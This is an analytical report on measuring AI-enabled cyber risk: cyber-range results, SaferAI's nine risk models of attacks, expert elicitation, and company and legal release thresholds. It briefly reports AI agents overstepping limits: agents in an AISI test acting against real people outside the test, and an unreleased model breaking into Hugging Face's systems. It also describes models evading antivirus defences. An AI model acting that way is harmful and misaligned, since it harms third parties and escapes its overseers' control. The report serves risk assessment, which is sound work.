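Success on whole scenarios more than doubled, while scores on single network tasks could rise by at most six percentage points. This is roughly the expected pattern, because small gains on each step compound over a long chain. Compounding doesn't explain everything, since GPT-6 Astra never failed the first two kinds of task but still failed 41% of the time on whole scenarios. Some of those failures may be due to weak evasion, and others to difficulty in linking the steps. Irregular doesn't disclose the scenarios' networks or scoring criteria, so outsiders can't check what caused the failures.

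### When somebody is watching

These ranges probably differ most from a well-run company in having no one trying to stop the attack. The Last Ones has no active defenders or protective software, and a model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. Most other tests do not make up for this. *StealthBench* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for measuring what an attacking model achieves but not how well it avoids detection.

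The chance of detection also compounds over a long chain. If a defender had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each of 32 steps, a model that made no technical mistakes would finish only 19% of the time. A model that needed several attempts per step would do worse, so the persistence that raises scores in an undefended range could ruin an attack on a defended network.

In some of AgentCyberRange's networks, antivirus software blocks common attack tools, and an AI model playing the defender reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scans. When the antivirus deleted their tools, the attacking models altered them and quickly regained access. But they also left warnings in the logs and kept triggering honeypots, which are fake services set up to expose intruders. Simple automatic blocking therefore seems to offer limited protection, but an alert person with time to read the logs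 might stop many of these attacks.

Sperisen and colleagues argue that useful tests now probably need active defenders, because models have outgrown the simpler settings. They add that such tests are much more expensive to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model with a 40% completion rate against an inattentive security team might manage only 5% against an excellent one, so a score would reflect both the model and the defenders.

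Commercial software causes a similar problem. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, built a test network protected by a Microsoft product that combines the customer's settings with AI components that make their own decisions. They describe such products as black boxes. If Microsoft updates the AI components, two models tested a month apart may face different defences from the same product.

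A range without ordinary employee activity might be easier or harder to attack than a real office. Employees give an intruder cover with their logins and downloads, and they leave passwords where an intruder can find them. But they also complain when their computers behave strangely.

### Entry points, factories and the internet

The Last Ones begins after the attacker has gained access, so its completion rates cover only the part of the attack that follows the break-in. Anterola and colleagues note that the range uses a fixed way in so that results are comparable, whereas a real attacker can try phishing and, if that fails, a software flaw.

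Most ranges imitate office networks, but AISI's Cooling Tower imitates an industrial site, where computers control machinery and an attack could cause physical damage. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI warns that this doesn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. According to Yellow, the newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

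Realistic cyber tests can be dangerous. In one test, AISI gave agents internet access because real attackers have it, and the agents took sustained action against real people outside the test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest tests and resumed most work around the beginning of October 2026, with live monitoring and tighter control of internet access. These restrictions may leave the tested models with fewer tools than a criminal's model would have.

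### From a completion rate to a chance of success

A model's completion rate on a cyber range can be much higher than the probability of success needed in the formula for expected annual harm. Suppose, as an invented example, that a criminal gets into 20% of the companies they attack, the model would complete 70% of those intrusions if nobody interfered, and defenders stop half of the ones it would have completed. The probability of success is then 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50, or 7%, a tenth of the completion rate.

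The completion rate can also understate the risk. An extortionist doesn't need to control a whole network and may have stolen enough documents halfway through. A person can help when the model gets stuck. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in the espionage campaign Anthropic discovered in September 2025, an AI agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. No model completed The Last Ones until seven months later, so a model with a completion rate of zero had already contributed to successful attacks.

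Results depend on which network is chosen, even when a test is repeated. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 completions were all attacks on the same simulated company, so they are weak evidence of how it would do against 12 different ones. In AgentCyberRange, the best models took over nearly everything in some networks and got no further than the entry point in others. A risk modeller would need to know how many real companies resemble each kind of network, and how often attackers pick the weaker ones.

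Experiments on real networks, with the owners' permission, would help most. Researchers could run the same model in a range and on the networks of varied companies, then compare how far it gets in each. AISI plans to track how AI-assisted penetration tests perform on real systems. It has let models search for faulty settings in a staging copy of its own research platform, and over two weeks its staff found and fixed several real problems. Because defenders were searching their own system, the exercise doesn't measure how often an intruder would succeed.

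Human testers could also help relate results on a range to results on real networks. If professional testers normally take over a client's network half the time but complete a certain range nine times out of ten, the range would be easier than their usual work by a known amount. The comparison would apply to models only if the same things slow down people and models, which is doubtful for a model that keeps checking log files long after a person would tire but fails to search a wiki.

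To check whether real attacks stop at the same steps as attacks in the range, a modeller would need records of real attacks that include the stalled ones and show where each attacker gave up or got caught. If most real intruders fail because someone notices a strange login, while models in the range fail at reverse engineering, a higher completion rate in the range would be a poor guide to how many more companies will be harmed.

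## SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted attacks

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI published nine risk models that account for how many criminals there are, how often they attack and what each success costs the victim. Scores on puzzles, exploits and cyber ranges leave out these factors. Each model covers one kind of attack and estimates the yearly loss in dollars under three conditions: attackers get no useful help from AI, they have the best AI of late 2025, or they have a hypothetical AI that has saturated two benchmarks. The researchers warn against basing decisions on the exact figures. Their report is more useful for showing how such figures are derived, because it gives the reasoning behind every baseline number for one of the nine models.

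### Which attacks to model

Murray and colleagues rate the attackers in their risk scenarios on RAND's five-level scale of operational capacity (OC). OC1 covers an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, OC2 covers one to three people with about $10,000, and OC3 covers about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million. OC4 covers leading institutions with hacking skills, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND's scale rates operations rather than people, so "OC3 group" here means a group whose operations reach OC3 at most.

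| Scenario | Level | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Gets into a small firm's email and redirects the payment of an invoice |
| Data breach | OC2 | Buys login details, steals data and threatens to publish them |
| Access broker | OC2 | Steals login details with phishing and malware, then sells them |
| Denial of service | OC3 | Overloads a bank's or retailer's website, sometimes for a ransom |
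| Ransomware, small company | OC3 | Exploits a flaw in a server, steals data and encrypts files |
| Ransomware, large company | OC3 | Does the same to a company with up to a few thousand employees |
| Small infrastructure | OC4 | Cuts off tens of thousands of a regional power company's customers |
| Large infrastructure | OC4 | Cuts off about a million customers of a power company that serves several states |
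| Espionage | OC5 | Steals missile and aircraft designs with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

The researchers started from Google DeepMind's seven categories of attack methods. Some of these, such as phishing, are only one step in an attack, so the researchers worked with cybersecurity experts to define complete attacks. They kept combinations of attacker, target and method that were common, realistic and different from one another, and in which they expected AI to help noticeably. Because of that last criterion, a finding that AI helps in most of the nine scenarios is partly a result of how the researchers chose them.

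### From tactics to a probability

Murray and colleagues break attacks into steps using ATT&CK's tactics, which are broad enough to apply to many networks. They decided against the obvious alternative, an attack tree like those behind Irregular's scenarios, because one network can't represent a whole class of companies, data on any particular set-up are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities. They chose ATT&CK's tactics over the Cyber Kill Chain because the larger number of categories suits both an amateur's short attack and a state's long one.

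A tactic counts as a step only if failing at it would ruin the attack. For ransomware against a small company, the researchers kept 11 of the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK. They dropped Persistence because many attackers now finish too quickly to need it, Credential Access because stealing an administrator's password already counts as Privilege Escalation, and Defense Evasion because an attacker whose malware runs has evidently got past the antivirus program.

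The models keep Reconnaissance and Resource Development but set their chance of success at 100%, because a group that finds no target or has no tools never makes an attempt. AI can still improve this preparatory work, but experts have to count that benefit in another estimate, such as the chance that the malware runs. An expert who forgets this will leave the benefit out.

Where a tactic needs more detail, the researchers divide it into techniques and combine them in one of three ways. Suppose one technique works 50% of the time and another 40%, independently of each other:

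- **AND:** the attacker needs both, so the chance is 0.50 × 0.40, or 20%.
- **OR:** the attacker can try both and needs only one, so the chance is 0.50 + 0.40 − 0.20, or 70%.
- **CHOICE:** either would do, but the attacker can try only one. If attackers choose each technique half the time, the chance is 45%.

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is a product of conditional probabilities:

**P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)**

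Here s₁ means success at the first step, and the vertical bar means "given". The last term is the chance of completing the final step given success at all the earlier ones. That is a lot for an expert to keep in mind, so Murray and colleagues ask only for P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, B), the chance of completing a step given success at the one immediately before it, where B is the AI's benchmark score or the baseline. They argue that this gives the same overall probability, because the attack fails if any step fails.

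That reason is not sufficient. Suppose 100 intruders are inside company networks, and 50 of them gain administrator rights. Of those 50, 40 reach the file server. Another 40 intruders without those rights reach it using a stolen password. Only intruders with administrator rights can encrypt the files, and all 40 who reach the server do so, which means 40% of the attacks succeed. The shorter formula multiplies the share of intruders who gain administrator rights (0.50), the share who reach the server (0.80) and the share of those at the server who encrypt the files (0.50), which gives 20%.

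The shortcut is safe if nobody can complete a step without first completing all the earlier ones. In the example, it would work if reaching the file server required administrator rights. The error may be small in practice, because an expert asked about an intruder at the file server probably imagines one who has completed every earlier step.

The order of the steps can also lead to questionable probabilities. The researchers list Command and Control after Collection and give it a 90% chance of success. But an intruder who is collecting files remotely must already have a working connection, so the chance of Command and Control given success at Collection should arguably be close to 100%.

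### Two benchmarks out of 24

The researchers considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks as key risk indicators. They wanted tests that models had not yet saturated, that other researchers trusted and that resembled real attacks, with fixed scoring and tasks that could be ranked by difficulty. Most failed because they used multiple-choice questions or were graded by a language model. The researchers chose Cybench's puzzles and the BountyBench tasks in which a model must find and exploit an unspecified flaw.

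The model of ransomware against small companies uses BountyBench to help estimate the number of groups, their attempts and the early steps of the attack. It uses Cybench for lateral movement, encryption and the losses. It also uses Cybench for the chance that the victim pays, on the grounds that solving cryptography puzzles is some indication of how well the attacker can encrypt files. An AI could be very good at cryptography but bad at negotiating, and Murray and colleagues admit that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiations.

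As in the Cybench study, the hardest task an AI can solve represents its ability. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank 47 tasks in four ways and merged the lists. The best agent they knew of, OpenAI's Codex with o3, had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113, and the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, although it had solved only two of them. The estimates therefore describe the effects of an AI quite different from the real agent.

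### Ransomware against a small company

The worked example covers companies somewhat larger than the kitchen wholesaler, with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The attackers are groups of about ten people who use ransomware that someone else supplies.

Murray and colleagues estimate the number of such groups by assuming that ransomware developers have 700 affiliates, of which 200 are OC3 groups. They estimate that 40% of these groups attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in by exploiting software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a range from 1 to 40.

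SaferAI estimated the yearly attempts per group in three ways: about 150 from the working time available, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 from the number of successes a group might need to stay motivated. It settled on 200. The two higher estimates assume that roughly 10% of attempts succeed, but the success rate in the finished model is 6.4%. At that rate, the estimate from past successes would be about 550.

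The table shows the most likely values. The figures with AI come from simulated experts, which are language models prompted to answer as specialists.

| Risk factor | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | Saturated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Initial Access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Execution | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Privilege Escalation | 70% | 76% | 82% |
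| Discovery | 85% | 81% | 81% |
| Lateral Movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collection | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Command and Control | 90% | 93% | 93% |
| Exfiltration | 85% | 91% | 91% |
| Impact (encrypting the files) | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |

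Without AI, multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a 6.4% chance of success per attempt. The average loss per success is $815,000, made up of the recovery cost and 30% of the ransom. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would cause about $102 million of harm annually, by the researchers' rounded calculation. The same calculation for the other two columns gives success rates of 11% and 14%, and annual harm of about $258 million and $590 million.

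Some of the changes have nothing to do with AI. To save effort, the researchers did not ask for new estimates of steps with a baseline of at least 85%. Discovery still falls from 85% to 81%, and Exfiltration rises from 85% to 91%, apparently because of the curves fitted to the estimates. Together, the four steps without new estimates raise the chance of success by about 5%.

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with actual ransom payments. In the model, ten groups each collect about $2.1 million a year, or $21 million in total. These groups include 100 of the roughly 3,000 affiliates the researchers estimate exist. If all affiliates earned about the same, total payments would be around $600 million a year, which is reasonably close to the $813 million that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reported for 2024. However, this comparison checks only ransoms, which make up a fifth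 of the harm in the model, and it would not reveal errors that cancel out.

### What the simulation adds

Multiplying best guesses doesn't show how wrong the answer could be. Murray and colleagues therefore ask for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. A program fits a curve to these numbers. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and can lean towards either end. For quantities it uses a PERT distribution, a related curve with a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*. Its average is

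**(a + 4m + b) / 6**

If the number of groups could be anything from 1 to 40, with 10 the most likely, the average would be 13.5.

The curves then go into a Monte Carlo simulation like FAIR's, with 100,000 draws for the ransomware example. Each draw takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert, so a pessimist's estimates are not mixed with an optimist's.

With the best AI of late 2025, 90% of the simulated yearly losses fall between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, so the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. With AI that saturates the benchmarks, the range is $30 million to $2.9 billion. The two ranges largely overlap, although the most common loss rises from $103 million to $196 million.

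That $103 million isn't directly comparable with the $102 million baseline, so their similarity doesn't show that AI made no difference. The baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the most common result of a simulation, and these can be very different even with the same inputs. With the best AI of late 2025, the best guesses multiply to an 11% chance of success, but the most common simulated value is 1.6%. Many draws include a low value for at least one step, which makes the whole product small.

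### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine estimated the uplift for ransomware against small companies. Each expert had to estimate ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability, with a range and a reason for each of the 50 answers, under the same IDEA protocol as in the Cybench study. Estimating this one scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

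Many of the experts' reasons were not technical. When estimating the number of groups, some noted that a newcomer has to win a ransomware developer's trust. LockBit, once the largest operation of this kind, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates. Others thought newcomers could use old ransomware whose code is public, but victims might then not take an unknown group's threats seriously. When estimating the chance of payment, some expected AI to find more damaging documents and write more persuasive threats. Others replied that whether a victim pays often depends on company policy, and that professional negotiators would outdo an AI.

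Some answers were odd. One expert gave a figure only a third as high as the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Some experts also did not know when to be unsure. An expert who did should have given wider ranges for estimates that were further from the group's average. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range was 0.8 for one expert but only 0.08 for another.

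Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have been expensive, so Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. They gave it five personas, including a malware analyst, a threat intelligence analyst and a network defense specialist. (The persona headed "Security Software Developer" actually describes a compliance officer.) A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

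SaferAI tested this method on the scenario the human experts had estimated. For probabilities, the simulated experts' answers were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of the losses, they were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies its estimates together, halving those for groups, attempts and losses would reduce the total to an eighth. In some cases, the increase in total risk was more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with the simulated experts' estimates.

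The close agreement on probabilities is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone received the same baseline and a chance of success that starts at 70% can rise by at most 30 percentage points. A simulated expert that added a few points to every baseline might have matched the human experts nearly as closely. Quantities have no such ceiling, and the human experts disagreed with each other much more about them.

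The simulated experts were also inconsistent. The researchers told them that an AI able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones too, so their estimates should never have fallen as the tasks got harder, but some fell. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the estimates are circular, because they come from the same kind of system whose risk they are supposed to measure. A language model's estimate of how much language models can help criminals depends on its training data, and it might become less reliable as models get better at recognising when someone is evaluating AI.

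### Increases in seven scenarios and decreases in two

The estimated harm with the best AI of late 2025 was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest relative increase, which the simulated experts attributed to AI's help with researching victims and writing personal emails. They expected AI to help little with attacks on large power companies until it could build sophisticated exploits. The estimates showed no clear tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

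The estimated harm fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools can mislead their users and slow them down. That can happen, but a state's best hackers would presumably stop using a tool that made them worse.

A more convincing explanation is statistical. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. As an invented example, suppose the baseline loss runs from zero to $20 million, with $1 million the most likely. The PERT formula gives an average of $4 million. If a simulated expert raises the most likely loss by 20%, to $1.2 million, but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2.5 million, the average falls by about two-thirds, to $1.3 million.

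The two decreases are therefore probably artefacts. All nine models compare baselines from one process with AI estimates from another, so the same problem could have distorted the seven increases, which makes their size less believable than their direction.

The researchers use Shapley values, a method for dividing a joint result fairly among its causes, to find out which factor drives a change. In a model that only multiplies its factors, this means comparing the logarithms of their changes. If AI doubles the chance of success and raises the number of attackers by half, the harm triples. The logarithm of 2 is 63% of the logarithm of 3, so the chance of success accounts for 63% of the increase and the number of attackers for the other 37%.

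The researchers scale these shares so that their absolute values add up to 100%. If AI doubled one factor and halved another, the first would get 50% and the second −50%, even though the total harm would not change. A factor can therefore have a large share while making little difference in dollars.

None of the four main factors was the largest in every scenario. The number of attempts was never the largest, because the simulated experts thought more attacks would attract the police and require more infrastructure.

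The report gives two different lists of the tactics for which AI provides the most uplift. The summary lists Execution, Impact and Initial Access, while the detailed results add Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. In some scenarios, Initial Access has a negative share of the uplift. Both lists also depend on what the researchers left out. A scenario that omits Defense Evasion or fixes it at 100% can't attribute any uplift to it, however much AI helps attackers hide.

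The tactics with the most uplift are not necessarily the biggest bottlenecks. One way to measure a step's share of an attack's difficulty is to divide the logarithm of the step's success rate by the logarithm of the whole attack's success rate. Using the baseline best guesses for small-company ransomware, Execution accounts for 25% of the difficulty, Initial Access for 19%, Lateral Movement for 16% and Privilege Escalation for 13%.

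Based on the human experts' estimates, SaferAI ranks Privilege Escalation ahead of Lateral Movement at the baseline, possibly because its range extends down to 25%. The order reverses with the best AI of late 2025. If AI saturates the benchmarks, Initial Access becomes less of an obstacle and the two later steps matter relatively more. This makes sense because BountyBench's hardest tasks involve the kind of flaw that lets an attacker in. If the ranking is right, a company planning several years ahead should spend relatively more on limiting what an intruder can do once inside.

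Murray and colleagues also looked for target uplift by comparing small and large victims. For ransomware, AI increased the number of groups attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones, so there was no clear sign that criminals would switch to larger targets. For power companies, the number of attackers rose more for large targets, but successful attacks rose more for small ones. The method can't estimate the most worrying case, in which amateurs begin an attack that none of them attempts today, because it multiplies a baseline that would be zero.

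### After saturation

The saturated condition was hypothetical in late 2025, but AI has since met at least one of its two requirements. The first is solving a Cybench puzzle called Randsubware, ranked 38th of 42, and all the easier ones. Claude Mythos Preview met this requirement by April 2026, when it solved every Cybench task that Anthropic ran. The second is completing all 47 BountyBench tasks, including the one ranked hardest, which involves finding and exploiting a flaw in PyTorch Lightning. Models that find zero-days in browsers can probably do much of this, but scores on Cybench or ExploitBench don't establish that they can do all of it.

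Even if AI has fully met the condition, ransomware losses may not have risen by as much as the risk model predicts. Like the Cybench study, the estimate assumes that every group can use the AI without restrictions. It also assumes that companies defend themselves as they did before. Murray and colleagues left out safeguards because they thought determined criminals could get around them. Strong open-weight models make unrestricted use more realistic, but criminals still have to adopt them.

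The estimate isn't an upper limit either, because saturated benchmarks can't measure further improvement in AI. SaferAI says it is working on adding cyber ranges, incident records and transcripts of what AI agents do.

The human experts' estimates of harm rose much more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. BountyBench's tasks are more realistic, which may have made the experts more confident that a high score reflected real-world ability. The steeper rise could also be due to BountyBench's wider range of difficulty.

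### One broad question or many narrow ones

In an online discussion of the nine models, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger asked whether their detail makes the estimates any better. Roger suggested giving cybersecurity experts a full description of an AI and asking them directly how much damage they expect in a year. The experts could explain their reasoning and build their own models, but they would not have to fit their knowledge into someone else's formula.

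Roger's main worry was that a fixed formula leaves out factors that could greatly change the total. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more people will attempt it. If losses mount, companies will spend more on defence, and governments might step in. The easiest victims may already have been attacked. Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software, although this could backfire if they can't install the fixes quickly enough. An expert who estimates the total can account for all of this, at least roughly, but one who estimates the chance of lateral movement can't include it in that estimate.

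SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a standard textbook on expert judgement cites three studies in which breaking a question down gave better estimates. The studies date from 1988 to 1996 and were not about AI. With a broad question, each expert may also imagine a different attack, so the organisers can't tell whether two experts disagree about the risk or just have different attacks in mind. A single total also doesn't show a defender which step to work on.

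The researchers had also mentioned that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Roger thought this was a bad reason to prefer such questions. If experts agree on the details but still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the details fit together, and a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement.

The comparison between human and simulated experts gives some support to both sides. The two groups nearly agreed on the probability of each step, yet their totals could differ by a factor of more than ten, so groups can agree on narrow questions and still disagree widely about the total. But the breakdown also made it possible to trace the gap to the quantities, which would not have been possible with only two direct estimates of the total, such as $100 million and $1 billion.

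Neither side had tested the direct method on these scenarios. SaferAI would like to use both methods to find where the detailed model goes wrong, but has lacked the time and money. A direct estimate seems better for judging how bad things could get, provided the experts consider defenders and profits. The detailed models are more useful for choosing between defences, where only the relative size of the factors matters.

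### Independence, defenders and a missing test

Much of Roger's criticism concerns the assumption that the model's factors are independent. For a given expert and level of AI ability, the simulation draws each factor separately, as though the number of attackers were unrelated to their chance of success. This is the problem of correlated factors that Cox pointed out. If success rates tend to be higher when there are more attackers, the simulation understates the average harm.

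Estimating these connections would take a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues point out that five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45, and that someone has to guess another number for each connection. A more realistic model could therefore be less accurate. They recommend caution about detail when data are poor, because precise-looking steps can make a model seem more accurate than it is.

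The nine models also keep defences fixed while the attackers' AI improves. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. That may be true of a small company with a part-time technician, but it is less convincing for a large bank. Ransomware groups also change their methods, and some now only steal data, which the small-company model would count as a failed attack.

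Jackson and colleagues, who include SaferAI researchers, returned to these problems in September 2026 but published no new estimates. They suggest building several models on different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If the models give different estimates of yearly damage but all rank the same defence first, a company can still act on the ranking. They also warn that models of selected scenarios cover only part of the risk, so their results may work better as lower bounds. Adding up SaferAI's nine totals would therefore not give the world's AI-related cyber losses.

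The largest gap in SaferAI's work is that it has not compared the nine models' predictions with records of real incidents, though it says it plans to. In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make such a check easy, because a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage can be challenged if the damage stays the same. This works only if someone measures the relevant damage. A tenfold rise in the small-company ransomware scenario would add about $900 million a year, far too little to show up in estimates of global damage. To test the prediction, researchers would need records of each victim's size, how the attackers got in and what kind of group they were.

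## Using risk models to set release thresholds

A company that has trained a new model must decide who may use it and with what safeguards. Leading AI companies mostly base this decision on thresholds, which are levels of danger, defined in advance, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. SaferAI estimated the losses that AI might add but did not set a limit on how much loss is acceptable. Two papers from 2026 try to turn such estimates into release decisions.

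### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two threshold levels for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues compared it in July 2026 with the policies of Google DeepMind, which had one level, and Anthropic, which had none:

| Company | Level | What a model must do to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Remove a bottleneck to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
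| OpenAI | Critical | Build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with major attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Anthropic | None | |

Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned abilities such as finding new chains of zero-days, but left the exact threshold undecided. The February 2026 version dropped the category, although the company still tests for these abilities.

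OpenAI defines its thresholds by capability, so testers can check them before anyone outside the company has used the model. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by harm compared with a world without generative AI, but does not quantify "severe". Because Google DeepMind's tests measure skills, the two kinds of threshold are hard to separate in practice, and the Frontier Model Forum also lists Google's as a capability threshold.

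In April 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies led to different results. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, which brought extra safeguards and an access programme for trusted users. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold for it to trigger. Anthropic still kept Mythos Preview from the public. A company can therefore be cautious without a threshold, but outsiders have no commitment to hold it to.

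On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra was Critical, the higher level in its framework. It then began to rewrite the framework after another unreleased model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. That decision still used much the same definition of Critical as the 2025 text.

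The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It adds that AI could make human attackers far stronger before it automates anything. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found similar vagueness across the industry, in words such as "meaningful" and "significant". They also criticise companies for comparing a new model with existing AI instead of with no AI, because each model may then add only a little risk over the previous one while total risk keeps growing.

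A few companies have used numerical thresholds. The AI company Magic sets part of its threshold at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. In a 2023 draft, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an attacker's productivity on key tasks, but the company later removed this criterion.

### What the law requires

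The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced AI. Its Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define that term. In their September 2026 report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues see no consensus on what the state of the art is.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish their assessments and safeguards. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The law leaves the method of calculating this risk largely open. According to Anterola and colleagues, it penalises developers only for breaking their own frameworks, not for missing a common standard. A developer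 that commits to less is therefore less exposed to penalties.

Companies also have to decide who is responsible for managing risk. OpenAI does this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework and also covers the reporting of critical safety incidents.

### How a Bayesian network learns

Jackson and colleagues, then at the University of California, Berkeley, propose replacing yes-or-no limits with probabilities from a Bayesian network. Each node in the network represents a factor, such as the quality of a phishing message, and has several possible states, such as ordinary or expert. A table at each node gives the probability of each state for every combination of states in the nodes that feed into it.

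Suppose, as an invented example, that tests put the chance that a model can write expert-level phishing messages at 80%, and specialists put the chance that an attacker gets past its safeguards at 50%. If both are true, the attacker sends an expert message, and otherwise an ordinary one. The share of expert messages is then 40%. The victim's email filter lets through 20% of expert messages and 10% of ordinary ones. For the last step, the example can borrow real figures that Jackson and colleagues cite, an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on AI-personalised messages and 12% on ordinary ones. The chance that an attack ends in a click is

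0.40 × 0.20 × 0.54 + 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.050, or 5%.

Now testers attack the safeguards 80 times and get past them 16 times. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining this result with the specialists' guess by treating the guess as data, weighted by how confident the specialists are. If their guess of 50% carries the weight of 20 trials, it counts as 10 successes. Adding the real trials gives 26 successes in 100, so the estimate falls from 50% to 26%. This lowers the share of expert messages to 21% and the chance of a click to 3.2%.

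The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If an employee clicks on a malicious email, the probability that it was an expert message rises from 21% to 70%, because expert messages account for most of the clicks. A single incident like this provides very little evidence about how often safeguards fail in general. Revising those rates would require data on many incidents, including whether AI was involved in each.

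### The phishing case study

For their own case study, Jackson and colleagues collected evidence on both attack and defence:

| Part of the network | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Convincing, personal messages | AI-written messages got 54% of people to click, as many as human experts' messages did |
| Automation | An older ChatGPT model took 29 seconds on average to build a phishing page, but managed it only 31% of the time |
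| Volume | An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from 275,000 five years earlier |
| Detection | Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms |

The first and last rows come from the same study and nearly cancel out. If every AI-written message had to pass such a detector, only about 1.5% would get a click. The growth in volume is hard to attribute to AI, because about half of the five-year period came before ChatGPT was released.

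The network ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. Jackson and colleagues present it as an illustration and calculate no overall risk from it. They give no probability at which a company should hold a model back, and they acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning test results into the probabilities used in a network. Even a finished version would leave out how many emails criminals send and what each success costs, so its result couldn't be compared with SB 53's $1 billion.

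The method makes it easier to see what would change the risk estimate. A company could vary each factor to find out whether better filters or better safeguards reduce the risk more. But the model takes a lot of work to maintain. A node with ten causes, each in one of two states, needs a table of 1,024 rows, which someone has to fill in and revise as attackers change their habits.

### From ten kinds of attack to $67.9 billion

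Anterola and colleagues do calculate a total. They multiply volume, success and harm, where volume combines SaferAI's first two factors, the number of attackers and their attempts. They start from the estimate of $500 billion in yearly cybercrime damage and divide it among ten kinds of attack. Then they estimate what a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it:

| Kind of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of the extra attempts | Loss per success | Added harm a year |
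|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for logins | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware, smaller companies | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
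| Data theft, large companies | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Zero-day attacks on well-defended targets | 2,500 | 5% | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
| Attacks through suppliers | 700 | 5% | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
| Critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.01 billion |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | 2% | 0.1% | $10 billion | almost nothing |

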